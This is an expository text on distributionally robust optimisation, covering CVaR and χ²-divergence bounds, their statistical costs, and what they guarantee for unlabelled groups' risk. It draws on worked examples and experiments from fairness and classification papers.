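Here ρ must lie between about 22 and n. The bound fails with probability at most 2 exp(c₁ d ln n − c₂ρ) for constants c₁ and c₂, so ρ has to grow with the number of parameters d to keep this probability small. As in the earlier theorem, the bound is small if at least one good model has low variance.

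They also show that the selected model's risk exceeds its DRO score by at most about 11Mρ/(3n), plus a term of order M/n. The score can be computed from the training data, so it works as a certificate. But the constants are large. With M = 1, n = 1,000 and the smallest permitted ρ, the last term of the first bound is already 0.25.

### Estimating a median

To show that DRO can learn faster than ERM, Duchi and Namkoong use an example they call contrived. X is 0 with a small probability δ and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The task is to pick θ between −1 and 1 to minimise the expected value of |θ − X| − |X|. The best choice is θ = 0, where the loss is zero for every X and so has no variance.

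ERM returns the sample median, so if more than half of the observations are 1, it returns θ = 1, which has an excess risk of δ. With δ = 1/√n, ERM has an excess risk of at least 1/√n in at least 8.8 per cent of samples when n is at least 20, and in about 31 per cent when n is 10,000. DRO with ρ = 3 ln n has an excess risk of at most 45 ln(n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

That bound drops below 1/√n only beyond about 330,000 samples, but DRO does much better than the bound. For θ between 0 and 1, the loss is −θ when X = 1 and θ otherwise. With 10,000 samples, the DRO score over this range is therefore lowest at θ = 0 unless more than 53.7 per cent of the observations are 1. This practically never happens, because the expected share is 49.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A negative θ practically never scores lower than θ = 0 either.

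In another of their examples, X is either −B or B, and B is slightly more likely. ERM chooses θ = B or θ = −B, depending on which value is more frequent in the sample. If it chooses −B, its excess risk is 2δB, where δ is the difference between the two probabilities. Choosing θ = 0 gives a loss of exactly B for either value of X, and an excess risk of δB. DRO is unlikely to choose −B, but it may choose 0 even though B is better.

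### What robustness costs

Duchi and Namkoong find that, in large samples, DRO has the same variance as ERM but an additional bias. If the risk is smooth and curved around a unique minimum, the extra risk is proportional to ρ/n and to the square of the rate at which the standard deviation of the loss changes as one moves away from the best model.

For the loan applicants who all repay with probability 0.9, DRO adds 0.18ρ/n to ERM's excess risk of 0.09/n, so even ρ = 0.5 doubles the excess. For linear regression with squared loss, normally distributed noise and a correctly specified model, the slope is zero, so DRO adds no excess risk in the limit. Duchi and Namkoong describe this result as somewhat surprising.

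A simulation with 50 parameters shows the opposite extreme. The noise in the loss disappears exactly at the best model, which the paper acknowledges favours DRO. With noise of size 1 and 100 samples, the mean excess risk over 1,200 runs was 0.0076 for DRO and 0.042 for ERM. With 1,000 samples, it was zero up to rounding error for DRO and 0.0042 for ERM. Ordinary penalties on large coefficients would have pulled the solution towards zero, which was not the best model here. DRO does not favour any particular point in this way, because it depends on the parameters only through the losses.

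### Rare classes in two datasets

Duchi and Namkoong also tested DRO on real classification tasks. In one, a linear classifier predicts whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein sequence. The enzyme cuts 1,360 of the 6,590 sequences in the data. The table shows results on held-out data, averaged over 50 random splits.

| ρ | Error, all | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Mean logistic loss |
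|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% | 0.30 |

Going from ERM to ρ = 10,000 led to about six fewer errors among the roughly 136 rare cases in a test set, and about one more among the 523 common ones. The average logistic loss rose by nearly 80 per cent. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why errors fell while the loss used to train the classifier rose. The robust objective may make predictions on easy samples less confident, which would raise their logistic loss without moving them across the decision boundary.

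The other task was to assign news articles from the Reuters corpus to four categories. The training set was a tenth of the 804,414 articles, and the test set was the rest. Economics was the rarest category, with 15 per cent of the articles. Recall is the share of a category's articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct.

| ρ | Recall, economics | Precision, economics | Recall, overall | Precision, overall |
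|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 67.6% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| 10,000 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.8% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 93.1% | 91.2% |

At ρ = 100,000, the classifier's recall on economics articles rose by 9 percentage points, while its precision on them fell by 2.4 points. Recall also rose in the other three categories, which are more common. At ρ = 1,000,000, economics precision fell sharply. The adversary can then put all its weight on about 4 per cent of the training articles, so this may be another example of the problem with small tails.

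The successful settings also use much larger radii than the theory does. At ρ = 10,000 in the HIV experiment, the adversary can give zero weight to 77 per cent of the training samples. The guarantee for linear models doesn't apply there either, since it requires ρ to be of order d ln n but no larger than n, and the data have 50,960 features and fewer than 6,000 training samples. The experiments therefore give stronger support for using DRO to emphasise hard samples than for the theory of estimation error.

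Neither experiment included ERM with extra weight on the rare class, the obvious alternative when the class labels are known. Both also concern rare labels, so they don't show that DRO helps a demographic group whose members have all kinds of labels.

### Other divergences give the same penalty

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* shows that the link to the standard deviation holds for the χ² ball and for every other divergence of the form (1/n) Σ f(n pᵢ), where f is convex, is smooth near 1 and has its minimum of zero there. If f″(1) = 2, the worst-case loss is the mean plus √(ρ · variance/n), up to an error that becomes negligible relative to the square-root term as n grows. Only the curvature at 1 matters, because a radius of ρ/n allows smaller and smaller relative changes to the weights as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong's χ² divergence has f″(1) = 1, which explains their additional factor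 of 2, so the same ρ gives a different penalty in the two papers.

This approach generalises empirical likelihood, a statistical method that builds confidence intervals by reweighting the data. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest expected loss within the ball. If ρ is 3.84, the 95 per cent point of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, the interval for a fixed model's risk has 95 per cent coverage in large samples.

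For model P, this gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.55, although ten samples are too few to rely on the stated coverage. The usual normal approximation gives 0.05 to 0.55. Its lower end is below every observed loss, which can't happen with reweighting.

One can also minimise both ends of the interval over all models. If the best model is unique, the resulting interval contains the lowest achievable risk with the same coverage, and ρ need not grow with the number of parameters. This guarantee is weaker than the one above because it concerns the best model's risk, not the risk of the model DRO selects.

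*Statistics of Robust Optimization* also shows that, under mild conditions, the models DRO selects converge to those with the lowest risk. So with a radius of ρ/n, if only one model has the lowest risk, DRO and ERM both converge to it, however uneven its losses are.

### Why a little robustness is cheap

We can also subtract κ times the χ² divergence from the adversary's objective instead of setting a hard limit on the divergence. If no weight becomes negative, the score is then m + s²/(2κ), which penalises the variance rather than the standard deviation. This is a simple case of the result in *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization*, which covers a large class of divergences.

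In the earlier finding, the variance improved by an order of magnitude more than the mean worsened because the ERM solution minimises the mean loss but usually not the variance. A small step away from that solution therefore changes the mean in proportion to the square of the step, but changes the variance in proportion to the step itself.

For the loan applicants, κ = 5 moves the prediction from 0.9 to about 0.886. The mean loss rises by 0.0002 while the variance falls by 0.0039, about twenty times as much. At κ = 10, the reduction in variance is about half as large, but the rise in the mean is only about a quarter as large. (The ratio between the two depends on the units of the loss, so twenty has no special meaning.)

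The argument does not cover large amounts of robustness. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) find the same pattern for rewards on new data and develop a method for choosing the robustness parameter from the data. They warn that too large a value gives overly pessimistic solutions.

### Solving large problems

Finding the worst weights exactly requires the losses of all n samples at every step, which is slow for large datasets. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* estimates the robust objective on small random batches instead. For convex losses that don't change too steeply, the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within ε of the minimum doesn't depend on the number of samples or parameters. Up to logarithmic factors it is of order

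- 1/(τε²) for CVaR,
- 1/(κε²) for a χ² price of κ, and
- r/ε³ for a χ² ball of fixed radius r.

The paper proves that the first two rates can't be improved in the worst case. For CVaR, an earlier bound for training with a single running threshold grew as 1/τ², so the improvement is tenfold at τ = 0.1.

Batches underestimate the robust loss, as the previous section showed for CVaR. The bias is at most of order 1/√(τb) for CVaR with batches of b samples, and of order 1/b with a χ² penalty. In experiments with linear models on images of digits and photographs from ImageNet, the resulting error was negligible even for batches of 10. The bias was large in the earlier example, but an objective that is too low everywhere can still have its minimum in nearly the same place. An unbiased estimator that occasionally draws much larger batches did worse in practice because it was noisier. The batch methods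 needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use all the data, and the robust models did better than ERM on new data.

In later work, *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) speeds up the penalised version by reducing the noise in the updates to both the model and the sample weights. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues) adapts DRO to the optimisers commonly used for neural networks, which adjust their own step sizes.

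Choosing the radius takes more computation, since each candidate value normally requires solving the problem again. Lam and Lakhnichi, in *Fast Variability Approximation*, avoid this by training with ERM once and then shifting the solution in a direction derived from statistical theory. This fits the large-sample result above, where DRO differs from ERM mainly by a predictable bias.

### A separate budget for each sample

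All these methods use one limit for the whole set of samples, so a few very hard samples can take most of the additional weight. *Adaptive Sample-Level Framework Motivated by Distributionally Robust Optimization with Variance-Based Radius Assignment* (Sravon, Mazumder and Ibrahim, 2025) proposes Var-DRO, which gives each sample its own budget εᵢ and keeps its weight between exp(−εᵢ)/n and exp(εᵢ)/n. The budget grows with the variance of the sample's loss over the course of training, so a sample whose loss stays at about the same high level would have a small budget.

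To find the worst weights, the algorithm first sets every sample's weight to its lower limit. It then raises the weights to their upper limits in order of decreasing loss, until they add up to 1. With a lower limit of zero and the same upper limit for every sample, this procedure gives CVaR.

The budgets of stable samples also matter. Raising the weights of P's two hard samples from 0.1 to 0.15 each requires lowering the weights of the other eight by an eighth, so each of those eight needs a budget of at least 0.13. If their budgets were zero, no weight could move to the hard samples, whatever budgets the hard samples had. Var-DRO therefore sets a minimum budget.

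| Test accuracy | ERM | DRO with one KL budget | Var-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 88.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 57.4% | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Waterbirds, overall | 82.0% | 83.5% | 83.9% |

Of the corruptions reported individually, glass blur and shot noise showed the largest gains over ERM, at about 4 percentage points each. ERM did better on elastic distortions, with 76 per cent compared with 72 per cent. Sravon and colleagues report one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs. They also use label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain answers, and don't separate its effect from that of the budgets.

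In Waterbirds, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, so a model may learn the background instead of the bird. The usual test is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. Sravon and colleagues suggest that gains in overall accuracy often reflect gains on this measure, but they report only overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether Var-DRO helped the rare combinations.

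### Four robust losses in language-model training

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, compared several of these objectives. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to behave the same way however a prompt is split into tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads. For each prompt, they computed the loss on eight different splits. The robust losses reweight these eight values within each prompt, not across prompts.

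The experiments tested four ways of weighting the losses: CVaR as the average of the two largest losses, CVaR with a running threshold, exponential weights as in the tilted loss, and the χ² ball. The exponential weights and the χ² ball were tuned for each prompt so that their weights had the same χ² divergence from uniform as weights split equally between the two largest losses. This separates the effect of the weighting's shape from the effect of its strength.

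All four losses reduced the success rate of the attack type used in training to 0.5 per cent or less when the model always gave its most likely response. The running threshold and the exponential weights each had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, in five of the eight attack tests. The average of the two largest losses was never the best on the seven tests that differed from the training. The χ² ball had the highest scores on three general benchmarks, with 56 per cent on knowledge, 70 per cent on mathematics and 55 per cent on following instructions.

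Averaging the two largest losses takes three backward passes per prompt, including one for the standard split, while the exponential and χ² weights take nine because nearly every split can receive some weight.

Wolf and colleagues trained only one model per loss, with a single random seed, so the ranking may be due to chance. In one test, attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time with the two largest losses and 3 per cent with the running threshold, although both estimate CVaR. The threshold version also subtracts each prompt's mean loss first. In a separate experiment, replacing the average of the largest losses with a plain average over all splits changed attack success by an amount within the variation between seeds.

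## What control over samples guarantees for groups

A robust objective takes the worst loss over many reweightings of the samples. One of these gives equal weight to every member of some group and no weight to anyone else, so the worst reweighted loss is at least as high as that group's risk, even if nobody knows who belongs to the group. The strength of this guarantee depends on the aggregator and on the group's share of the data, p.

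### Bounds on a group's risk

If a loss vector has standard deviation s, then by the law of total variance, s² is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. Neither part can be negative, so the standard deviation of the group risks, weighted by group size, is at most s for any grouping.

To get a bound for a single group, compare it with everyone else. If the group's risk L lies d above the mean, the risk of the rest must lie pd/(1 − p) below it. The variance between the two is

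p · d² + (1 − p) · (pd/(1 − p))² = d² · p/(1 − p).

This cannot exceed s², so

L ≤ m + s√((1 − p)/p).

By the same argument, the gap between the group's risk and the risk of the rest is at most s/√(p(1 − p)).

CVaR gives a second bound. The group's risk puts a weight of 1/(pn) on each member, and CVaR allows weights up to 1/(τn). For any τ ≤ p, CVaR therefore allows the group's weighting, so L is at most the CVaR at τ. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that this holds for any distribution, including one where many people have the same loss.

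Both bounds are exact for the two hard samples of model P (a loss of 0.1 on eight samples and 1.1 on two). With p = 0.2, the standard deviation bound on the risk is 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, and the CVaR at τ = 0.2 is also 1.1. The bounds differ for other shares. The table also includes the χ² ball from the previous section, with the smallest radius that covers every group of share p.

| Share p | CVaR at τ = p | χ² ball | Mean and standard deviation |
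|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

No bound that covers all groups of share p can be lower than the CVaR at p, because the worst share p of the samples is itself such a group. The CVaR at τ gives a weaker guarantee for groups whose share p is smaller than τ. If losses are non-negative, such a group's total loss can't exceed the total loss in the tail, so its risk L is at most τ/p times the CVaR. For example, P's CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 0.5, which guarantees that a group of two has a risk of at most 1.25.

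The guarantee also covers groups that someone defines after the model is in use. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) applies it to hospitals that train a model together without sharing patient records. All hospitals use the same CVaR threshold, so the tail contains the worst-off patients overall. Suppose one hospital has both of P's hard samples among its five patients, and another has the remaining five. If each hospital takes its own worst 20 per cent, the two tails average (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6, well below the hard patients' risk of 1.1. With a shared threshold, the tail consists of the two hard patients and the bound holds.

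At τ = 0.2, P has the same CVaR as the earlier model with a loss of 1.1 on everyone. To rule out such needless harm, Papadaki and colleagues give the average loss a small weight ε in the objective. With ε = 0.1, P scores 1.02 and the other model scores 1.10.

These inequalities all compare group risks with sample losses on the same data. Applying them to new cases also requires estimating the population's CVaR. The sample CVaR has an error of order 1/√(τn), as in Brown's bound, and *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that no estimator achieves a better order in the worst case. Averaging the losses of τn known group members gives an error of the same order, so estimating the bound without group labels takes little more data than estimating the group's risk with them. However, the bound may be far above the group's actual risk.

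### Averaging within groups cannot raise the score

The bounds are examples of a more general result. If an aggregator is convex and law-invariant (Williamson and Menon's axioms F1 and F7), replacing every sample's loss with its group's average can't raise the aggregator's value.

For a group of two with losses 0.1 and 1.1, the averaged vector (0.6, 0.6) is halfway between (0.1, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.1). Those two vectors have the same score because order doesn't matter, so by convexity their average scores no higher. For larger groups, the averaged vector is the mean of all the vectors formed by reordering losses within groups, and the same argument applies. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) uses the term dilatation monotonicity for the property that averaging within groups never raises the score.

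The proof doesn't use monotonicity in the losses, so the result covers the mean plus any multiple of the standard deviation, as well as CVaR, the χ² ball and the tilted loss. It does not cover the median, which isn't convex. P's median loss is 0.1, but if we split the samples into two groups of five with one hard sample in each, both groups have a risk of 0.3, so the median group risk is also 0.3.

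The result does require weighting each group by its size. If P's two hard samples form one group and the other eight form another, equal weights give higher values for the groups than for the samples:

| | Individual samples | Two groups, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Williamson and Menon weighted men and women equally in their experiments, so CVaR on the samples does not bound their group objective at the same τ. Lowering τ to the smallest group's share of the samples gives a valid bound without group labels. CVaR is then at least as high as every group's risk, and therefore at least as high as any weighted average of those risks.

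### Equal group risks leave the samples free

Equal group risks don't guarantee even sample losses. P's two groups of five have equal risks, although the sample losses are uneven. If losses are non-negative, a group's risk does limit each member's loss, but only weakly. In a group of five with a risk of 0.3, no member's loss can exceed 1.5, and in a group of a thousand with the same risk, the limit is 300.

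Equal risk across some groups does not guarantee equal risk across others. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) describes an example by Michael Kearns and colleagues in which a model has small losses on Black men and White women and large losses on Black women and White men. Comparing the races, or men with women, shows no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

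Making losses more even across samples can make them less even across particular groups. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on each sample in the first group of five and 0.4 on each sample in the second. Its average loss is 0.3, the same as P's, but its standard deviation is 0.1 and its largest loss is 0.4. P's risk is 0.3 on both groups, so the higher group risk rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though the upper bound for a group of half the samples falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

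The share of the unevenness that lies between groups therefore matters in practice. Speicher and colleagues measured it with the generalised entropy index, which in their experiments is the variance divided by twice the squared mean. They applied the index to each person's benefit, which is 2 for an undeserved acceptance, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved rejection. In their ten-person example, where the classifier accepts half of each group, the groups' average benefits are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. The index across all ten people is 0.2, and differences between the groups account for only 0.025 of that.

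They prove that dividing groups further never lowers the part between groups. When every person is a separate group, that part is the whole index. (The Gini index doesn't split into two such parts, but averaging within groups can't raise it either.)

Researchers divided defendants in the COMPAS criminal justice data by gender and race and varied how many a logistic regression classified as low-risk. The total inequality index reached about 0.6, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01, so a bound on between-group inequality based on the total would be very loose for these groups. Three types of classifier had similar accuracy (65 to 67 per cent) and total inequality (0.134 to 0.151), but the random forest had a much smaller between-group part for some groupings, such as gender.

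Speicher and colleagues found that closing gaps between groups can raise total inequality when they used the same data and limited the difference in false negative rates between White and non-White defendants. One of their theorems explains why this can happen. It compares two classifiers at the same accuracy, one that minimises total inequality and one that minimises only the inequality between groups. If the second has less inequality between groups than the first, its inequality within groups must be higher by more than that difference.

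### The radius that covers a group

For DRO, we can calculate how large the χ² ball must be to contain a given group. The group's members have weights of 1/(pn), so n times their weight differs from 1 by 1/p − 1. Everyone else has a weight of zero, which is a difference of 1. In Duchi and Namkoong's convention, the radius must be at least

r = ½ · [p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)] = (1 − p)/(2p).

Putting this radius into their formula, mean plus √(2r) standard deviations, gives the same bound as the law of total variance. The ball can give a tighter upper bound because its weights can't be negative, which is why the table above shows 1.10 instead of 1.50 for p = 0.1.

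| Share p | Radius r | ρ = rn for 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 45,000 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 495,000 |

Conversely, a ball of radius r covers every group whose share is at least 1/(1 + 2r). Variance regularisation typically uses a small ρ. With ρ = 5 and 10,000 samples, r is 0.0005, so the ball covers only groups that make up more than 99.9 per cent of the data. The ball includes a population in which a group's share rises from 20 to 21.3 per cent, but not one in which it rises to 22 per cent. With more samples and the same ρ, the ball covers even less.

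To protect small groups, the radius r must therefore stay constant as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for linear models allows an r of at most 1, so the ball can't cover groups smaller than a third of the data. In their HIV experiment, the ball at ρ = 10,000 covered groups of about 23 per cent or more, close to the rare class's 21 per cent share.

### When badly served users leave

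*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a constant radius to address a problem that can grow over time. For example, if a speech recogniser does badly on a minority accent, people with that accent may stop using it. The next version is then trained on less data from them and may do even worse on their speech.

In this model, each group gains a fixed number of new users per round and keeps a smaller fraction of its existing users when its risk is higher. The service then retrains on everyone who remains. It has no information about the groups, their sizes or how many there are.

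They show that this process can be unstable even if it starts out fair. Suppose two equally large groups have the values −1 and 1, the model predicts one number for everyone, and the loss is squared error. ERM predicts 0, so everyone has a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay is exp(−loss), about 37 per cent remain in each group. If one group then becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction moves towards its value, that group's loss falls and more of its members stay. Under these dynamics, a small relative difference in size grows by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10 per round, until the model serves almost only one group. With absolute error, the prediction jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function can prevent this.

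Their remedy is to train with χ² DRO in every round, using only a lower bound on the smallest group's share. They set the radius to (1/p − 1)², defining the divergence without the factor of ½. In that convention, the smallest sufficient radius is 1/p − 1. For p = 0.2, they would therefore use 16 where 4 is enough, and a radius of 16 covers groups down to 5.9 per cent. This makes training more cautious than intended, but the guarantee still holds. (For a group larger than half, their radius would be too small, but the smallest of several groups can't be that large.)

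With the smallest sufficient radius, the robust loss is

minimum over η of [ η + √(1/p) · √(mean of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²) ].

As in the threshold formula for CVaR, samples with losses below η have no effect, but here the excesses over η are squared, so very high losses get extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues chose this ball because it is easy to optimise and worked better in their tests than balls based on other divergences.

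They also give a condition under which a group never falls below the assumed minimum share. Suppose no group keeps more than 90 per cent of its users per round, the minimum share is 20 per cent, and the group makes up 30 per cent of new users. Its share does not fall below 20 per cent as long as it keeps at least 1 − 0.1 × 0.3/0.2 = 85 per cent of its users per round. DRO can ensure this if the robust loss is low enough, but the operator of a real service would rarely know the retention function well enough to check.

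In a simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 users per round, and the fraction who stayed equalled the classifier's accuracy on their group. A single linear classifier could do well on both groups, but the best one for either group alone had only 50 per cent accuracy on the other. With ERM, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. DRO kept it at about 80 per cent. Even when a group made up 1 per cent of the data, DRO's accuracy on it was 75 per cent.

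In the other experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems on real people. They trained the systems on 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had divided into African-American English and Standard-American English. They varied the proportions of the two dialects and trained five systems with ERM and five with DRO. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, 1,000 in total. The researchers then used the answers to simulate how the user base would change.

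For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent, while both fell slightly for Standard-American English. This is encouraging evidence that DRO can help a real linguistic minority without labels. However, the workers retyped other people's tweets, and nobody actually left a service over several rounds. Satisfaction under DRO was also higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. Comments suggested that people particularly valued help with slang, so the training loss didn't fully match what users wanted.

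Hashimoto and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the "minority" that DRO finds may not be a group that has suffered discrimination. The bound is tightest when everyone in a group has a similar loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a subgroup with a high loss, since DRO then focuses on that subgroup even if another group has a higher average loss.

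### Protecting every group at once

CVaR treats all groups above a minimum size equally and gives smaller ones a weaker guarantee. Why not protect groups of every size equally? Khani and colleagues study this question with the maximum weighted loss discrepancy, which is the largest value over all groups g of

w(g) · |L_g − m|,

where L_g is the group's risk and w(g) is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 1 for men and women and 0 for all other groups, this measures an ordinary group gap.

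If w is 1 for every group, nobody can estimate the discrepancy reliably from a sample. Suppose everyone in one population has a loss of 0.5, so the discrepancy is zero. A second population is the same except that one person in 20,000 has a loss of 0 and one in 20,000 has a loss of 1. Each of these rare types is a group whose risk differs from the mean by 0.5, so the discrepancy is 0.5. But a sample of 1,000 people from the second population contains neither type about 90 per cent of the time, and it then looks the same as a sample from the first. A larger sample doesn't help, because the rare types could be rarer still.

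Khani and colleagues therefore use weights that shrink with the group's share, w(g) = pᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = ½, the discrepancy in the second population is only 0.0035. For any such k, the group with the largest weighted discrepancy consists of either the samples with the highest losses or those with the lowest, so after sorting the losses, one needs to check only about 2n groups instead of 2ⁿ. A smaller k protects small groups more strongly but requires much more data. The number of samples sufficient for an accuracy of ε is of order 1/ε^(2 + 2/k), which is 1/ε⁴ for k = 1 and 1/ε⁶ for k = ½.

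The choice k = ½ connects this measure to the standard deviation. If M is the discrepancy with these weights and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

M ≤ s ≤ M√(2 − 4 ln M).

The left-hand inequality follows from the law of total variance. The right-hand one is a partial converse: if the weighted discrepancy is small for every group, the sample losses can't be very uneven. It doesn't contradict the example with two groups of five, because M also takes into account the group formed by the two hard samples. For P, M is √0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36 and s is 0.4. (P's largest loss is 1.1, which affects the right-hand inequality but not the left.)

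In experiments on crime rates, incomes, credit ratings and COMPAS, Khani and colleagues added a penalty on the loss variance to logistic regression. They computed the variance separately for each true label, since wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one have different consequences. The penalty halved this variance and raised the average loss by 2 to 3 per cent. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by 29 per cent, and the bound on how far a group's risk can exceed the mean falls by the same proportion. The tighter bound is useful given the small rise in average loss, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular group's risk fell.

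Even with group labels, testing more groups requires more samples. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that reliably testing the largest gap requires a number of samples proportional to the number of groups, and twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups. If an auditor instead tests the CVaR of the gaps across groups, the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the number of groups, which is about 1,000 here. However, the auditor may then miss a large gap that affects very few groups.

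### Shifts that have nothing to do with demographics

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, object that these guarantees are too broad, because a DRO ball wide enough to cover demographic changes also contains many other changes. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the training data and could make up anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the people the model later serves. They calculate that a KL ball needs a radius of at least 1.15 to cover that range. A ball that large also includes populations where the features and outcomes within each group have changed. The worst case may be one of these populations, which would make it a poor guide to how the model would do under a demographic change.

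In model P, for example, each group of five has one hard sample, so changing the groups' proportions leaves the average loss at 0.3. But the smallest χ² ball that covers both groups has a worst-case loss of 0.7, and the CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 0.5. Robust training would concentrate on the two hard samples even though neither group is worse off. The COMPAS results of Speicher and colleagues suggest that a gap this large between the bound and the actual group risks is realistic.

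At least in DRO on a training sample, the adversary can only reweight existing samples, and the radius limits how much, so Taturyan and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the ball allows arbitrary corruption. But a KL ball's limit suits groups badly, because the adversary can still put a lot of weight on a single sample. With 10,000 samples and a radius of 1.15, that sample can have about 17 per cent of the total weight, compared with at most 0.05 per cent under CVaR at τ = 0.2. The objection is much stronger against a KL ball than against CVaR, whose bound is always the risk of some group of the chosen size.

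Their alternative is to change only the proportions of the groups. With two groups, this gives the same set of populations as group DRO, which minimises the largest group risk. They use it to control rates of positive predictions, which the bounds in this section don't cover. For example, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly has zero loss on everyone, but if 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would repay, its acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points.

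A narrower set gives a more informative guarantee when the designer knows which groups matter and has their labels for training. It does not protect a group that nobody listed; CVaR and Hashimoto and colleagues' method address that case. A narrow set can also omit changes that occur. When Taturyan and colleagues trained on census data from California and tested on 11 other states, the prediction rate under their method still varied somewhat with the states' racial composition. They attribute this to differences between the states other than their group proportions.

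*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) offers a compromise. An auditor chooses attributes Z, such as age and region, estimates the expected loss for each combination of their values, and computes the CVaR of these expected losses. This CVaR bounds the risk of every sufficiently large group defined through Z, including intersections nobody has listed. By the result on averaging, it can't exceed the CVaR of the individual losses, and the two are equal if Z includes all the features and the outcome.

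Leaving the outcome out of Z removes variation due to chance. If P's high losses are pure chance, the CVaR of the expected losses is 0.3 at any τ, but the CVaR of the observed losses at τ = 0.2 is close to 1.1 in a large sample. The auditor needs the attributes in Z and a good estimate of the expected losses, but doesn't have to decide in advance which combinations count as groups. The auditor can also set a maximum acceptable risk and find the smallest group size at which the model stays within it. If model P's ten losses are expected losses and the limit is 0.5, the smallest size is half the population.

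## When the objectives change nothing or do harm

Minimising a bound on group risk helps only if it produces a better model than ERM does. Often it produces the same model. When the model does differ, the cause may be a few wrong labels, or a penalty that decreases when the model gets worse for the people it serves well.

### Zero-one loss leaves little to aggregate

Suppose a classifier gets a share e of n samples wrong. Its zero-one losses are then en ones and n − en zeros. If e is at least τ, the worst τ share of the losses are all ones, so CVaR is 1. If e is below τ, the tail contains every error and some correct samples as well, so CVaR is en/(τn). Together,

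CVaR = min(1, e/τ).

When each sample's loss is either 0 or 1, a classifier's CVaR, its average loss on the worst fraction τ of samples, never falls as its error rate rises. A classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and show that ERM and CVaR have the same solutions if the lowest achievable error rate is below τ. If it is τ or higher, every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't be used to choose between them.

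Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for DRO with f-divergences, the family that includes χ² and KL. For a χ² ball of radius r, the earlier formula gives a classifier with error rate e a score of e + √(2r · e(1 − e)), until the score reaches 1 at e = 1/(1 + 2r). The scores differ from the error rates but rank the classifiers in the same order. With r = 0.5, for example, an error rate of 10 per cent scores 0.4 and one of 20 per cent scores 0.6.

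For example, suppose two classifiers each get 10 of 100 applicants wrong. The first misclassifies everyone in a minority of ten people, and the second misclassifies one in ten people in each group. The minority's error rate is 100 per cent under the first classifier and 10 per cent under the second, but both classifiers have a CVaR of 0.5 at τ = 0.2. As Hu and colleagues point out, a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error rate is therefore just keeping the most accurate one.

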